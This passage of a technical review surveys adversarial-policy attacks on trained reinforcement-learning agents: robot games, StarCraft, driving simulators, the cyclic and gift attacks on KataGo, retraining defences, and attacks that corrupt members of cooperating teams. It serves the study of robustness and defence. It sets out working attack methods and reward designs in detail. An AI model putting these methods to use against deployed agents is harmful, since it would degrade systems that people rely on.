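To test whether the adversary was obstructing the runner or confusing it, Gleave and colleagues masked the runner's observations, replacing the opponent's position with a fixed, typical starting position. The masked runner won 99 per cent of episodes against the adversary, compared with 14 per cent for the normal runner. The adversary could obstruct the masked runner just as much as the normal one, so the damage must come from what the runner sees. But masking hurt the runner against an ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47 to 78 per cent.

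Gleave and colleagues tested whether a trained agent would fail against any unfamiliar opponent, using one opponent that moved at random and one that went limp. Both won less than 1 per cent of episodes in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, so unfamiliar behaviour alone is not enough to beat the agent in those games. In Kick and Defend they won 30 to 50 per cent. A goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker fails to score, so an adversary's win rate in that game partly reflects the kicker's own mistakes.

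They also recorded the activations inside the victim's network, which are the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an action. They fitted a statistical model to the victim's activations against an ordinary opponent, then measured how probable its activations against other opponents were under that model. The adversary induced the least probable activations, and the random opponent induced ones that were only slightly more probable. Since the random opponent almost never won at sumo or You Shall Not Pass, unusual activations can't explain the attack by themselves.

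One hypothesis for the weak result in Sumo Ants is that the adversary controls too little of the victim's observation. An ant's position takes 15 numbers, while a humanoid's takes 24. Image classifiers tend to be easier to fool when their inputs have more components, and the same may be true of policies when the adversary controls more of the observation. But a four-legged body is also harder to topple, even when its policy chooses poor actions. A cleaner test would keep the body the same and train victims that observe different numbers of the opponent's joints.

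### Weak play or a specific failure

Filan (2020), introducing an interview with Gleave, said the adversaries' silly-seeming behaviour exploits a "bug" in one opponent. Alternatively, the victims may have been weak players that any determined opponent would have beaten.

In You Shall Not Pass, the evidence suggests that the adversary exploits a bug in the victim's policy rather than blocking well. The masked runner does worse than the unmasked one against an ordinary blocker, yet it beats the adversary almost every time, so the adversary can't be a strong blocker in general. As in rock-paper-scissors, the policies have no consistent order of strength. Self-play works best when there is such an order, because a policy that learns to beat its earlier versions then improves against every opponent. An adversary trained against a superhuman Go program fits the same pattern, since amateurs can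 beat the adversary. Kneeling in the sumo ring is harder to classify, because it is a stable posture and a victim that falls over while tackling a stable opponent may simply wrestle badly.

You Shall Not Pass is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. If the runner and its usual blocker had been at equilibrium, no new blocker could have done better against the runner than the old one. The rise in the blocker's win rate from 47 to 86 per cent therefore shows that more than 680 million steps of self-play had not reached an equilibrium. This rise is a lower limit on the runner's weakness, since a better adversary might win even more often. However, it can't distinguish ordinary incompetence from a strange blind spot, because either can make a player fall short of equilibrium.

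### What retraining achieved

The obvious defence is to train the victim against its adversary. Gleave and colleagues tried this in You Shall Not Pass, and the adversary's win rate fell from 87 per cent to about 10 per cent. A victim trained only against the adversary lost its ability to get past an ordinary blocker. A victim trained against both kept more of that ability, but it still lost to the ordinary blocker in 57 per cent of episodes, up from 48 per cent before the training.

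Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runners and trained new adversaries against them. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. Unlike the first adversary, they won by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. The researchers take this as encouraging, because the adversary now had to make contact and could no longer win by posture alone. This was one round of retraining in one game, so it is unclear whether further rounds would leave the adversary with nothing to exploit or only replace one weakness with another. Liu and colleagues later proposed a form of adversarial training with a provable guarantee.

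### Steering the victim's actions

An adversary that receives a reward only for winning has to discover the victim's weaknesses by luck. Wu and colleagues added a second objective, which rewards the adversary for changing the victim's next action a lot while changing its next observation only a little:

$$\|\hat a-a\|_1-\|\hat o-o\|_1.$$

Here $o$ and $a$ are the victim's next observation and action in recorded play, and $\hat o$ and $\hat a$ are the ones that would follow if the adversary acted differently. One extra network predicts $\hat o$, and another, a proxy model that imitates the victim's policy, predicts $\hat a$. Like the per-step attack, the objective favours small changes, but it uses a penalty instead of a fixed limit.

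The victim does not attend to its opponent equally at every moment. In Pong, for example, it may be following the ball. Wu and colleagues therefore multiply the new objective by a weight that changes from step to step. They use the proxy's gradients to estimate how much each part of the observation matters, and then feed the proxy only the parts that describe the adversary, scaled by importance. If its output changes by an amount $I$, the weight before rescaling is

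$$\lambda=\frac{1}{1+I}.$$

When the opponent's position is enough to predict the victim's action, $I$ is small and the weight is high. This weighting is a gradual version of a timing rule, because the adversary acts at every step but learns to concentrate on the steps where the victim responds to the opponent's position.

The adversary trained by Wu and colleagues won on average about 60 per cent of episodes in You Shall Not Pass and 100 per cent in a version of Pong, compared with about 50 and 90 per cent for the method of Gleave and colleagues. It reached 50 per cent in You Shall Not Pass after 11 million steps instead of 20 million. The new objective brought no improvement with a constant weight, and with a random weight the win rate fell to about 40 per cent, so the benefit depends on weighting the right moments. The attack requires extra access, because the attacker has to know what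 the victim observes and does at every step to train the two networks. Wu and colleagues also found that a retrained victim could beat the adversary but lost its ability to beat ordinary opponents.

### Games that are not zero-sum

In a zero-sum game, an adversary that maximises its own reward also minimises the victim's. This is not true of many other games, where both players may receive the same penalty for a draw or earn points during play. In the strategy game StarCraft II, an adversary that earns reward for gathering resources may learn to do that instead of attacking the victim.

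Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, trained the adversary to maximise the difference between its own expected return and the victim's, $V_\alpha-V_v$. The adversary can estimate $V_v$ without seeing the victim's observations. Freezing the victim leaves a single decision maker, so the victim's expected return depends only on what the adversary does, and the adversary can train a second value network for the victim using its own observations. It still has to know the victim's rewards, which Guo and colleagues consider realistic because players can usually see the result of a game and statistics such as units destroyed. If the game is zero-sum, $V_v=-V_\alpha$, so the difference is $2V_\alpha$ and the method has no advantage over the original.

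In StarCraft II the new adversary won 98 per cent of games, compared with 31 per cent for the original method. In Sumo Ants, Guo and colleagues kept a rule that a fall from the arena before any contact counts as a draw. Their adversary exploited this rule by learning to throw itself from the arena before the victim could reach it, so neither agent won often.

They also repeated the masking test in all five games, this time setting everything the victim could see of its opponent to zero. The table gives the percentage of matches in which the victim won or drew.

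| Game | Adversary of Guo and colleagues: victim sees it | Same adversary: victim is blind to it | Method of Gleave and colleagues: victim sees it | Same method: victim is blind to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 14 | 94 | 45 | 97 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 26 | 98 | 48 | 97 |
| Sumo Humans | 53 | 67 | 65 | 68 |
| Sumo Ants | 86 | 87 | 91 | 95 |
| StarCraft II | 2 | 24 | 64 | 98 |

Blinding the victim removes almost all of its vulnerability in the first two games, so the adversary wins those games through what the victim sees. In Sumo Humans, most of the losses remain, which supports the suspicion that these victims simply wrestle badly. Blinding does not affect the loophole in Sumo Ants, because the adversary needs no reaction from the victim to exploit it.

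In StarCraft II, the new adversary still beats a blind victim in 76 per cent of games. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign of a stronger attack, but it could equally mean that the adversary plays StarCraft well. The retraining results also suggest that it does. Before retraining, the victim won 46 per cent of its games against an ordinary opponent, and after practising against a mixture of ordinary opponents and the adversary it won 83 per cent. In the four robot games, the same retraining changed the victim's win rate by at most 7 percentage points. If the adversary had merely exploited an odd blind spot, practice against it should not have made the victim so much better at ordinary StarCraft.

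Protection also depended on which adversary the victim was retrained against. In StarCraft, a victim retrained against the new adversary avoided defeat in 99 per cent of games against the older kind, but a victim retrained against the older kind avoided defeat in only 4 per cent of games against the new one. These tests used existing adversaries, so an attacker who trained another adversary against the retrained victim might do better.

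### Adversaries with a limited view

Real opponents may see only part of the environment. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *SUB-PLAY*, studied a chase in which the victims are a team of slow predators that see everything, and the adversary controls faster prey with an incomplete view. In different tests, they limited the prey's view by hiding each predator at random, by restricting how far the prey could see, or by adding a forest that hid any agent inside it.

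The method splits the game into cases by how many predators the prey can currently see, and the prey learns a separate policy for each case. With three predators there are four cases, from none visible to all three. During play, the prey counts the visible predators and switches to the matching policy.

Some cases come up too seldom to learn from. In one setting, all three predators were visible 65 per cent of the time and none were visible only 4 per cent of the time. The method therefore copies experience from one case to another. If case $k$ makes up a share $O_k$ of all experience, and this share is no more than a half, the probability of copying a record from case $j$ is

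$$(0.5-O_k+\sigma)^{|j-k|/\sqrt n},$$

capped at 1, where $n$ is the number of cases and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their shares. In the setting just described, a record made with all three predators in view has a probability of about 0.7 of joining the data for two visible predators, and about 0.6 of joining the data for none. Rare cases receive more copies, and similar cases share more.

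In a test with two prey, where each predator was hidden a quarter of the time, the predators caught SUB-PLAY's prey in 58 per cent of episodes. They caught prey trained by the method of Gleave and colleagues in 78 per cent, prey that moved in straight lines in 90 per cent, and prey trained by self-play in 92 per cent. Training the attack took about 2 per cent as long as training the predators. Five rounds of retraining did not make the predators safe.

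Much of this success may come from ordinary good play. The successful prey run to the edge of the map at full speed and then dodge, which is a sensible use of their greater speed. The attack works even when the prey can't see the predators, so it can't depend on reacting to them. Prey trained by self-play did no better than prey that moved in straight lines, so there was plenty of room for ordinary improvement. However, when Ma and colleagues tested the successful prey against simple hand-written predators, the prey were caught in 31 per cent of episodes, slightly more than the 26 per cent for straight-line prey. At least part of their success is therefore specific to the trained predators. A masking test would help settle the question, but the experiments don't include one.

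### A bystander as adversary

In all these cases the adversary takes part in the victim's contest. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement too. Its adversaries are neutral units in StarCraft II and other cars in a driving simulator. They neither fight nor help the victims and, unlike hostile teammates, don't have to belong to the victims' team.

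A bystander has nothing to win, so it has no natural reward to maximise. Peng and colleagues construct one from two ways the victim can fail, by suffering damage or by running late, and set their relative weights by hand. To score each step they would need to see the whole field, which a bystander can't. They use an LSTM, a network with memory, to estimate the reward $\hat r_t$ at each step from what the neutral agents observe, and train it to minimise

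$$\Big(R_{\text{end}}-\sum_t \hat r_t\Big)^2,$$

where $R_{\text{end}}$ depends on whether the victim completed its task. This fixes only the total. Many ways of dividing it among the steps fit a single episode equally well, so the network has to learn which situations matter by comparing many episodes. On one StarCraft map it nevertheless cut training from 18 million episodes to 2 million, compared with a traditional reward.

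On four StarCraft maps, the victims won 95 to 100 per cent of games without an attack and 0 to 10 per cent with the neutral adversaries present. Their success rate fell from 100 to 12 per cent on a simulated highway and from 72 to 28 per cent at an intersection.

These effects are large, but their cause is unclear. The main comparison is between an attack and no attack, with no test of neutral units that stand still or move at random, so it can't show whether the attackers confuse the victim or only obstruct it. On a highway, three cars can cause trouble for others simply by getting in the way. Even a perfect driver can't always avoid someone who wants to cause a crash, so a high success rate in driving doesn't prove that the victim has a flaw. Gleave and colleagues restricted themselves to zero-sum games for this reason.

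On one StarCraft map, retraining raised the victims' win rate under attack from 0 to 80 per cent but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95 to 35 per cent. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a defence for two-player games, did better with one victim and one adversary. The victim won 82 per cent of games under attack and 98 per cent without an attack. After Peng and colleagues changed the number of adversaries and retrained them, the victim's win rate under attack dropped to 38 per cent.

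### Rewards written by a language model

Wu and Guo and their colleagues designed their objectives by hand and used them unchanged in every game. ARCS, the attack in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to write a reward function for each victim. The model writes four candidates from a description of the game. The attacker briefly trains an adversary with each, and the model compares the results, picks the best candidate and writes four more. Four rounds, with 32 calls to the model, were enough.

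The second stage of ARCS concentrates on critical states, which it finds by replacing actions with random ones. In Sumo Humans, random actions in these states raised the victim's failure rate from 65 to 88 per cent, while the same number of random actions in other states raised it only to 68 per cent. ARCS then trains the adversary further with an objective, applied only in the critical states, that rewards small changes to the victim's observation and large changes to its action. This objective is close to that of Wu and colleagues.

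The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each attack succeeded.

| Environment | Method of Gleave and colleagues | Method of Guo and colleagues | Language-model reward | Language-model reward and critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | 37 | 51 | 60 | 65 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51 | 74 | 80 | 85 |
| Kick and Defend | 68 | 80 | 87 | 91 |
| Highway merge | 33 | 38 | 53 | 60 |
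| Highway exit | 28 | 41 | 51 | 55 |
| Highway cut-in | 27 | 33 | 51 | 54 |

The second stage added 3 to 8 percentage points to every method, including the two older ones. The written rewards made a bigger difference, especially in the driving tasks, where they added 10 to 18 points to the better of the older methods.

In sumo, the reward that GPT-4o wrote encourages the adversary to stay upright, control the ring and unbalance its opponent, which are largely the aims of ordinary good wrestling. The higher success rate in that game may therefore come from better wrestling. The experiments with ARCS don't include a blinded victim, so they can't show how much of it comes from exploiting this particular opponent.

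## Adversarial play against Go programs

The robot runners and wrestlers that Gleave and colleagues attacked played below human level, so the attack might have failed against a stronger victim. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games when KataGo was set to play far above human level, although the adversary loses to human amateurs.

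In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who controls more of the board wins.

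### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible next move, together with an estimate of who will win. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then explores possible continuations. Each "visit" starts at the current position and walks down the tree of continuations until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. When it is KataGo's turn at position $x$, the walk continues to the next position $c$ that maximises

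$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\hat\pi(c\mid x)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average evaluation of the positions explored so far from $c$ onwards, $\hat\pi(c\mid x)$ is the network's probability for the move that leads to $c$, and $S$ is the number of positions explored below a point in the tree. The first term favours moves that have led to good evaluations. The second favours plausible moves that the search has seldom tried, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. On the opponent's turns, the search looks for the move that is worst for KataGo. After the search, KataGo usually plays the move it explored most.

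KataGo plays better with more visits per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits per move.

### A search that allows for blunders

Wang and colleagues could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the outputs, but did not use its parameters or gradients. They call this grey-box access. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this access to it.

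The attack adds a tree search to the training method from the robot games. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, so it assigns traps a low value. Suppose a move wins if the victim blunders and loses otherwise, and the victim blunders 90 per cent of the time. An ordinary search would value the move at close to 0. Wang and colleagues' search draws the victim's replies from the victim's own network, so it values the same move at about 0.9.

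This method models the victim as playing without search, so it underestimates a victim that does search. A more accurate version runs the victim's full search at each of its turns. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, that could take about 2.5 million network evaluations per move. The version without the victim's search was good enough for the main attack.

The adversary's network started from random values and had 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40. An adversary that loses every game learns little, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against early versions of KataGo. As its win rate rose, they moved on to stronger versions and then had KataGo search more deeply.

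### Winning by passing

The first adversary secured one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board, where KataGo was dominant. Human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them before counting. But under the computer rules used in these games, such stones stay on the board and prevent the opponent from scoring the area around them unless the opponent has completely secured it. KataGo passed as if it had already won, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead.

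This adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, after training with only 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo. Wang and colleagues had configured KataGo for the rules used in these games, which were also among the most common in its training. This counts against dismissing the adversary's wins as a technicality. The attack works only against very shallow search. When KataGo used 8 visits, the adversary won 88 per cent of games with the accurate model of the victim and 15 per cent with the one that needs less computation.

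Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it had legal moves outside its own secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. But the patch created a new weakness in standoffs where whoever moves first loses stones, because the right move there is to pass. Another adversary learned to set them up.

### The ring that KataGo fails to defend

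Training against the patched victim produced the cyclic attack, which unfolds as follows:

1. The adversary builds a small group in an area where KataGo is strong.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside, often playing elsewhere in between.
4. KataGo could still save the ring, for example by connecting it to other stones or capturing part of the group inside. It plays elsewhere instead.
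5. The adversary fills the last liberty and captures the entire ring, which usually decides the game.

KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

The cyclic adversary won every game when KataGo played without search, and 97.3 per cent when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It won 82 per cent at a million visits and 72 per cent at 10 million, where a move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The last two figures are based on 50 games each, so they could be off by ten points or more. At 10 million visits, KataGo also ran 1,024 search threads in parallel, which tends to weaken its play for a given number of visits.

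Search helps so little because the same network evaluates the positions the search reaches. If the network misjudges the ring now, it will probably still misjudge it three moves later, so the search has to reach positions close to the capture to detect the danger. Looking further ahead also takes much more computation. If a search spread its visits evenly over five plausible moves per turn, increasing the visits from 4,096 to 10 million would extend it by fewer than five moves.

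### A weak player that beats a strong one

KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, yet the adversary beats KataGo. The robot games had the same circular pattern, but some researchers had expected it to fade in programs as strong as KataGo.

Limited training does not explain the adversary's weakness at ordinary Go, because the same amount of computation could have produced a superhuman player by ordinary training. The adversary's training took 2,223 days of computation on a V100, a data-centre chip, or about 14 per cent of KataGo's total. An early KataGo needed only 513 such days to overtake ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals.

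Without retraining, Wang and colleagues' adversary also beat Leela Zero in 6.1 per cent of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5 per cent, even though its search still predicted their moves using KataGo as the model. The adversary loses to amateurs and should almost never beat a superhuman program, so even these low rates suggest that the programs share the weakness.

People can exploit it more reliably. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned the cyclic attack from game records and used it without computer help. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* rates Pelrine at about sixth dan amateur, which is strong but not professional. Pelrine beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90 per cent of games, and won even after giving it nine handicap stones. With that advantage, a human professional would beat practically any opponent. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero at 100,000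 visits, and others have used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Attackers can therefore develop a strategy on an open program and use it against one whose network they cannot access.

### Three defences and the adversaries that beat them

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences by training new adversaries against each defended program. The table gives the results.

| Defence | New adversary | Victim's visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
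|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions (KataGo, December 2023) | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Known attack positions (KataGo, December 2023) | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known attack positions (KataGo, May 2024) | Cyclic, with a bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and training | Final adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and training | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
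| Vision transformer network | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023 KataGo, playing without search, was beating the original adversary in 94 per cent of games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 chip-days, and it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The networks that Tseng and colleagues attacked had more than twice as much of this defensive training. In February 2024 the developers added positions from two of the new attacks in the table, but another adversary beat the updated program by inducing it to build a larger ring.

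In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo needlessly places two stones where the adversary can capture them, as if it could then capture one back. However, the rules forbid any move that recreates an earlier board position, and the adversary arranges the board so that this rule blocks the recapture. This gives the adversary time to save a large group that should have died. The mistake is odd because KataGo's network receives the moves this rule forbids as part of its input. The attack is less effective against deeper search, and training the adversary took only 6 per cent of the computation used to train the victim.

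People could also replicate these attacks, with varying difficulty. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website, reports that Pelrine made the gift attack work only at 1 visit. The retrained cyclic attack succeeded at 512 visits after more than 20 failed attempts. The bigger ring succeeded against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits after two failures.

Tseng and colleagues next alternated between training the victim against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved victim. In each round, the victim played 18 per cent of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill. After nine rounds, it lost only a few per cent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. The final adversary still beat it with a new cyclic attack that placed a small group inside the ring. A person would defend against all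 these variations in much the same way, but the victim did not generalise from the earlier attacks to the new one.

The nine rounds did make the victim harder to attack from outside. A separately trained adversary, which never played the intermediate victims, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096, and further training brought little improvement. The original adversary, by contrast, had quickly progressed from beating shallow search to beating deep search. An outsider attacking a finished program would not have played the intermediate victims either, so the 42 per cent in the table may overstate the risk from such an attacker. But the separate adversary used less than 5 per cent as much computation as the victim, so an adversary with more computation might do better.

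KataGo and the other programs mostly use convolutional networks, whose layers combine information from neighbouring points. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points within a single layer. It lost to a retrained cyclic adversary, and even the original adversary won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, so distance is unlikely to explain the failure.

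The transformer program trained for only 563 chip-days and needed 32,768 visits to reach the level of the best humans, so at 65,536 visits it was much weaker than KataGo with the same number of visits. The 78 per cent in the table therefore does not show that transformers are more vulnerable.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got a more encouraging result with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer designs. They had the original cyclic adversary play on from 24 positions that already contained rings. The adversary beat a convolutional network in 70 per cent of games and the mixed network in 24 per cent. But they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested had also done well against old attacks.

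Defending against a known attack takes little computation compared with finding one. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the victims. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a program fully, if researchers can find ways to generate them with less computation. They also propose updating the victim while an attacker is still learning to exploit it, so that the attacker no longer has the frozen victim its training method depends on.

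### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong. He still calls the research problem "unsolved" because liberties, eyes and neighbouring groups can combine in too many ways for hand-made examples to cover.

Wu also explains that rings are confusing because two eyes that look false can still keep the group alive. Players usually treat an eye as false, and therefore no protection, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. People can be fooled by rings at first, but they usually understand the exception after a few examples.

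KataGo has since adopted transformers itself. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that the new network gives stronger analysis and makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. This is evidence of better ordinary play, but it doesn't show that the network can resist a new adversary.

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). Shin received a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 17 points. He also had five hours of basic thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). In the second game, Shin used a large opening sequence to settle much of the board early and then protected his lead. He won through ordinary strong play rather than by exploiting the program, and he needed considerable help from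 the match conditions.

In August the former world champion Ke Jie said that people could now beat the best programs by playing dumb. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quotes Ke describing chaotic moves that the program passively follows until it loses, even with a nine-stone advantage. The method and the nine stones closely match the cyclic attack, although Ke did not describe a ring. Ke also said that the trick would have beaten AlphaGo, which won all three of their games in 2017. That is plausible because many similar programs share the weakness, but Ke was not reporting a test against AlphaGo.

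### A general failing or one bad pattern

Wang and colleagues conclude that greater capability does not always bring adequate robustness. Go should have been a favourable case for robustness because the adversary has few ways to interfere, training consists entirely of trying to beat an opponent, and KataGo is superhuman by a wide margin. Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is this hard to achieve in Go, it will probably be harder in less restricted settings.

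The same evidence also supports a narrower interpretation. Almost every attack that still works against deep search uses a ring, while the passing and gift attacks become less effective. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on a ring position and on the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. They found clear differences only in a few channels at layer 26, and training on ring positions altered those same channels. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post about KataGo that predates the attacks, already lists blind spots for unusual shapes among the known weaknesses of superhuman programs.

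Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness, since an opponent that plays the same way is unlikely to explore such positions. But the networks Ju and colleagues trained learned from a million human games without any self-play, and the convolutional one still lost most of its games from ring positions. The rarity of rings in the training games may therefore matter more than whether people or programs played those games, although these networks were much smaller than KataGo's.

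Even if the weakness is this specific, KataGo's developers had not removed it by May 2024, after well over a year of targeted training. The attacks also show that superhuman average play does not guarantee sound play against every opponent. Deeper search made every cyclic attack less successful, so greater capability may still improve robustness. Measuring how much it helps would require adversaries with equal training budgets to attack weak and strong versions of the same program.

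The narrower interpretation also needs testing. Some training methods keep a varied population of opponents, or aim directly for a policy that no opponent can exploit. DeepNash used the second approach to master the board game Stratego. Tseng and colleagues suggest that such methods might discover the cyclic attack during training and eliminate it. If a strong Go program trained this way still lost to a new adversary, self-play would no longer be a sufficient explanation. A new weakness unrelated to rings would also be evidence against the idea that one board pattern is to blame.

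## Attacking some members of a cooperating team

KataGo's adversaries had to beat it as opponents. When the victim is a team, an adversary can also corrupt what a few members observe or do, and the others have to deal with the effects.

### How a team trains together and acts separately

In a cooperative setting, several agents act at the same time and receive the same reward. Each agent $i$ sees only a local observation $o^i$, such as the part of a battlefield around it. A shared reward encourages coordination but makes it hard to tell which agent earned it (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026, *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*).

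A common solution is to give the training procedure information that the agents will not have after training. In QMIX, which was used to train most of the teams in this section, each agent has its own network, which estimates Q-values $Q^i$ from local observations. During training, a second network combines these with the full state of the game to estimate the team's return, $Q^{tot}$. This network is designed so that $Q^{tot}$ never falls when one of the $Q^i$ rises. After training, each agent can therefore ignore the second network and take the action with its own highest Q-value.

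The adversary compromises a set $M$ of $m$ agents out of $n$, so $m$ is a third budget beside the perturbation size and the step budget. If it alters their observations, the team's joint policy becomes

$$\tilde\pi(\mathbf a\mid s)=\prod_{i\in M}\pi^i(a^i\mid\hat o^i)\prod_{j\notin M}\pi^j(a^j\mid o^j),$$

where $\hat o^i$ is a false observation. The compromised agents still follow their own policies. An adversary that controls actions instead replaces the first group of factors with any behaviour it likes. This is the stronger attack, since it can produce every action that a false observation could provoke, and others besides. Where agents exchange messages, these provide another channel.

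Teams also fail without an adversary. Gross and colleagues look for situations in which agents that are not under attack choose incompatible actions, even though each takes the action it rates highest. The effect of an attack therefore has to be measured against how often the team fails without one.

### One compromised unit in a StarCraft team

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one that proposed the preference gap, published the first attack on such a team in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each unit on the team is an agent and the game controls the enemy. Their team had two units called Stalkers and three called Zealots, and faced an identical force. The adversary could alter the observations of one Stalker, which it picked in advance.

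The attack has two stages:

1. With the other four agents fixed, choosing the Stalker's actions is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. A DQN learns which actions lower the team's reward the most.
2. At each time step, a gradient method alters the Stalker's observation until the Stalker takes the chosen action.

The first stage requires learning because $Q^{tot}$ is a poor guide to which actions would harm the team. QMIX trains $Q^{tot}$ assuming that every agent will act well, so its estimates become unreliable when one agent does not.

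The second stage was harder than fooling an image network because the observation has only 96 features, and changing a single one, such as the Stalker's health, tends to move all the Q-values in the same direction and leave their order unchanged. Lin and colleagues therefore changed two features at a time, picking pairs that would raise the target action's Q-value and lower the others. They tried small changes first, then larger ones if those failed. In the first stage, they also penalized target actions whose Q-values were far below that of the preferred action, because it was hard to make the Stalker choose those actions.

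Without an attack the team won 99.8 per cent of its games and earned a reward of 20. Under the attack it lost every game, and its reward fell by 10.62. Controlling the Stalker's actions directly lowered the reward by 10.65, so false observations were almost as effective as full control. The changes to each observation were large, though, adding up to 8.3 on average, as much as moving four features from one end of their range to the other.

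Weaker perturbations worked better with a less ambitious target, the Stalker's lowest-Q action. At the smallest fixed step size, the team won 2 per cent of its games when the attack aimed for that action, but more than 80 per cent when it aimed for the learned worst actions, presumably because the Stalker seldom took them.

He and colleagues later tested AAT, their attack that accounts for earlier perturbations, on the same team. It reduced the team's reward more than a gradient attack designed for cooperative teams did, but they do not appear to have compared it with the two-feature method.

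### Whether a useless teammate explains the damage

Under the learned attack, the Stalker walked away from its team and hid until its teammates were nearly defeated. Then it approached the enemy and usually died. The team therefore fought most of the battle with four units against five, and a team may lose such a battle regardless of why its fifth member is absent.

Lin and colleagues' control experiment supports this objection. When the Stalker took random actions, the team won 3.4 per cent of its games and its reward fell by 8.9. Random behaviour thus accounts for 84 per cent of the reward lost under the best attack, and for nearly all the lost games. The results show that an adversary can make a unit useless by altering its observations, but they are much weaker evidence that deliberate sabotage harms a team more than a malfunctioning unit does.

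A team that is one unit short can still win. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that ten trained marines beat eleven computer-controlled ones almost every time. But those ten had trained for that battle, whereas the team that lost its Stalker had always had five members. *Model and Method*, a paper on attacks during training, criticizes the whole field on similar grounds, arguing that attacks on already trained teams may exaggerate the damage because the agents never learned to expect an attacker.

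To separate sabotage from mere absence, an experiment needs a setting in which random behaviour does little harm. Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Sparse Adversarial Attack in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, created one by limiting the attack to a few agents and a few time steps. They compare their adversary to a spy who sabotages the team only occasionally, to avoid being thrown out. It controls actions directly, and at each step it receives

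$$r'_t=-r_t-\lambda\sum_{i\in M}\mathbf 1[a^i_t\neq a^{i*}_t],$$

where $r_t$ is the team's reward and $a^{i*}_t$ is the action that agent $i$ would have taken by itself. Every altered action has a price $\lambda$, so the adversary learns to intervene only when this pays. Raising $\lambda$ makes the attacks rarer, though it doesn't fix their number.

The table gives the percentage of games the team won, with the share of steps attacked in brackets. When the adversary compromised five agents, the share applies to each agent.

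| Compromised agents | No attack | Random actions | Lowest-Q action at random times | Lowest-Q action timed by the preference gap | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 97.2 | 85.3 (20%) | 48.6 (20%) | 26.7 (40%) | 0 (18%) |
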